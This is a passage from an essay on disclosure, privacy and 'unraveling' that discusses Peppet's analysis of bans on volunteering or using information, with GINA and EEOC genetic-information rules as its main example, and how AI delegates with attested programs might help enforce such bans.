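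Banning people from volunteering information would stop this directly. US law bans banks from publishing the results of their official examinations. If healthy banks could publish them, customers might abandon the weaker banks, including some that would have recovered with help. Peppet doubted that such a ban could extend to individuals, because the US Constitution protects their right to speak about themselves.

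Even a complete ban on disclosure may fail if something else reveals the same information. Peppet cites a study by Kim of colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances and refuse applications that mention financial need. Students who need aid are less likely to apply through binding early-decision programs, because they would be unable to compare offers. A college can therefore admit fewer students who need aid by accepting more of the early applicants. A delegate's manner could similarly undermine a ban on volunteering information, as it did for the agents shopping for headphones.

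Peppet considered bans on using information the best protection, because a person gains nothing by proving a fact that the other side is not allowed to act on. His main example was the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which covers health insurers and employers. Congress took more than a decade to pass it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces GINA's rules for employers. According to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Discrimination*, employers may never use genetic information, including family medical history, when they hire, fire, promote or pay people, and they usually may not request, require or buy it. The act also restricts employers from disclosing workers' genetic information, but the rules the EEOC lists do not stop an applicant from volunteering her own good result.

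Federal regulations discourage a person with favorable genetic information from sharing it with an employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an employer that lawfully asks for medical information should tell people not to include genetic information. If it doesn't, receiving that information generally won't count as accidental. The employer therefore has its own reason to refuse genetic information, even when it is favorable.

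GINA still leaves some room for unraveling. One of the six exceptions the EEOC lists to the ban on acquiring genetic information lets employers collect it through voluntary wellness programs that meet certain requirements. This exception relies on consent, which Peppet considered inadequate when refusing looks suspicious. The ban on using genetic information should make refusing harmless, but only if employers obey it, and rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Peppet noted that many people doubted whether regulators could fully prevent employers and insurers from using genetic information.

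AI agents might make this kind of ban easier to enforce. An employer that made decisions with an attested program could prove that the program received no genetic data, much as a seller could prove that it set a price without reading a buyer's conversation. The employer's proof would have the same limits as the seller's, and it would also have to rule out other data from which the program could infer a genetic risk, such as a history of specialist appointments.

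A ban on use moves money from people with good records to people with bad ones, so Peppet expected people who would gain from disclosure to oppose the ban alongside the companies that want their data. The case for such a ban is stronger when people cannot change the fact in question. A ban on using driving records would make careful drivers pay for careless ones and remove a program that made people drive more safely.

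Support for a ban may also depend on when people vote on it. Peppet noted that Congress passed GINA before the average person had access to much genetic information. Most people then were in the position of Ana and Ben before the test, when both would have paid to keep the result sealed. People who learn they are healthy have a reason to oppose the ban. Laws that protect a new kind of record, such as a delegate's full log of its principal's life, may therefore be easiest to pass before people know what their own records contain.
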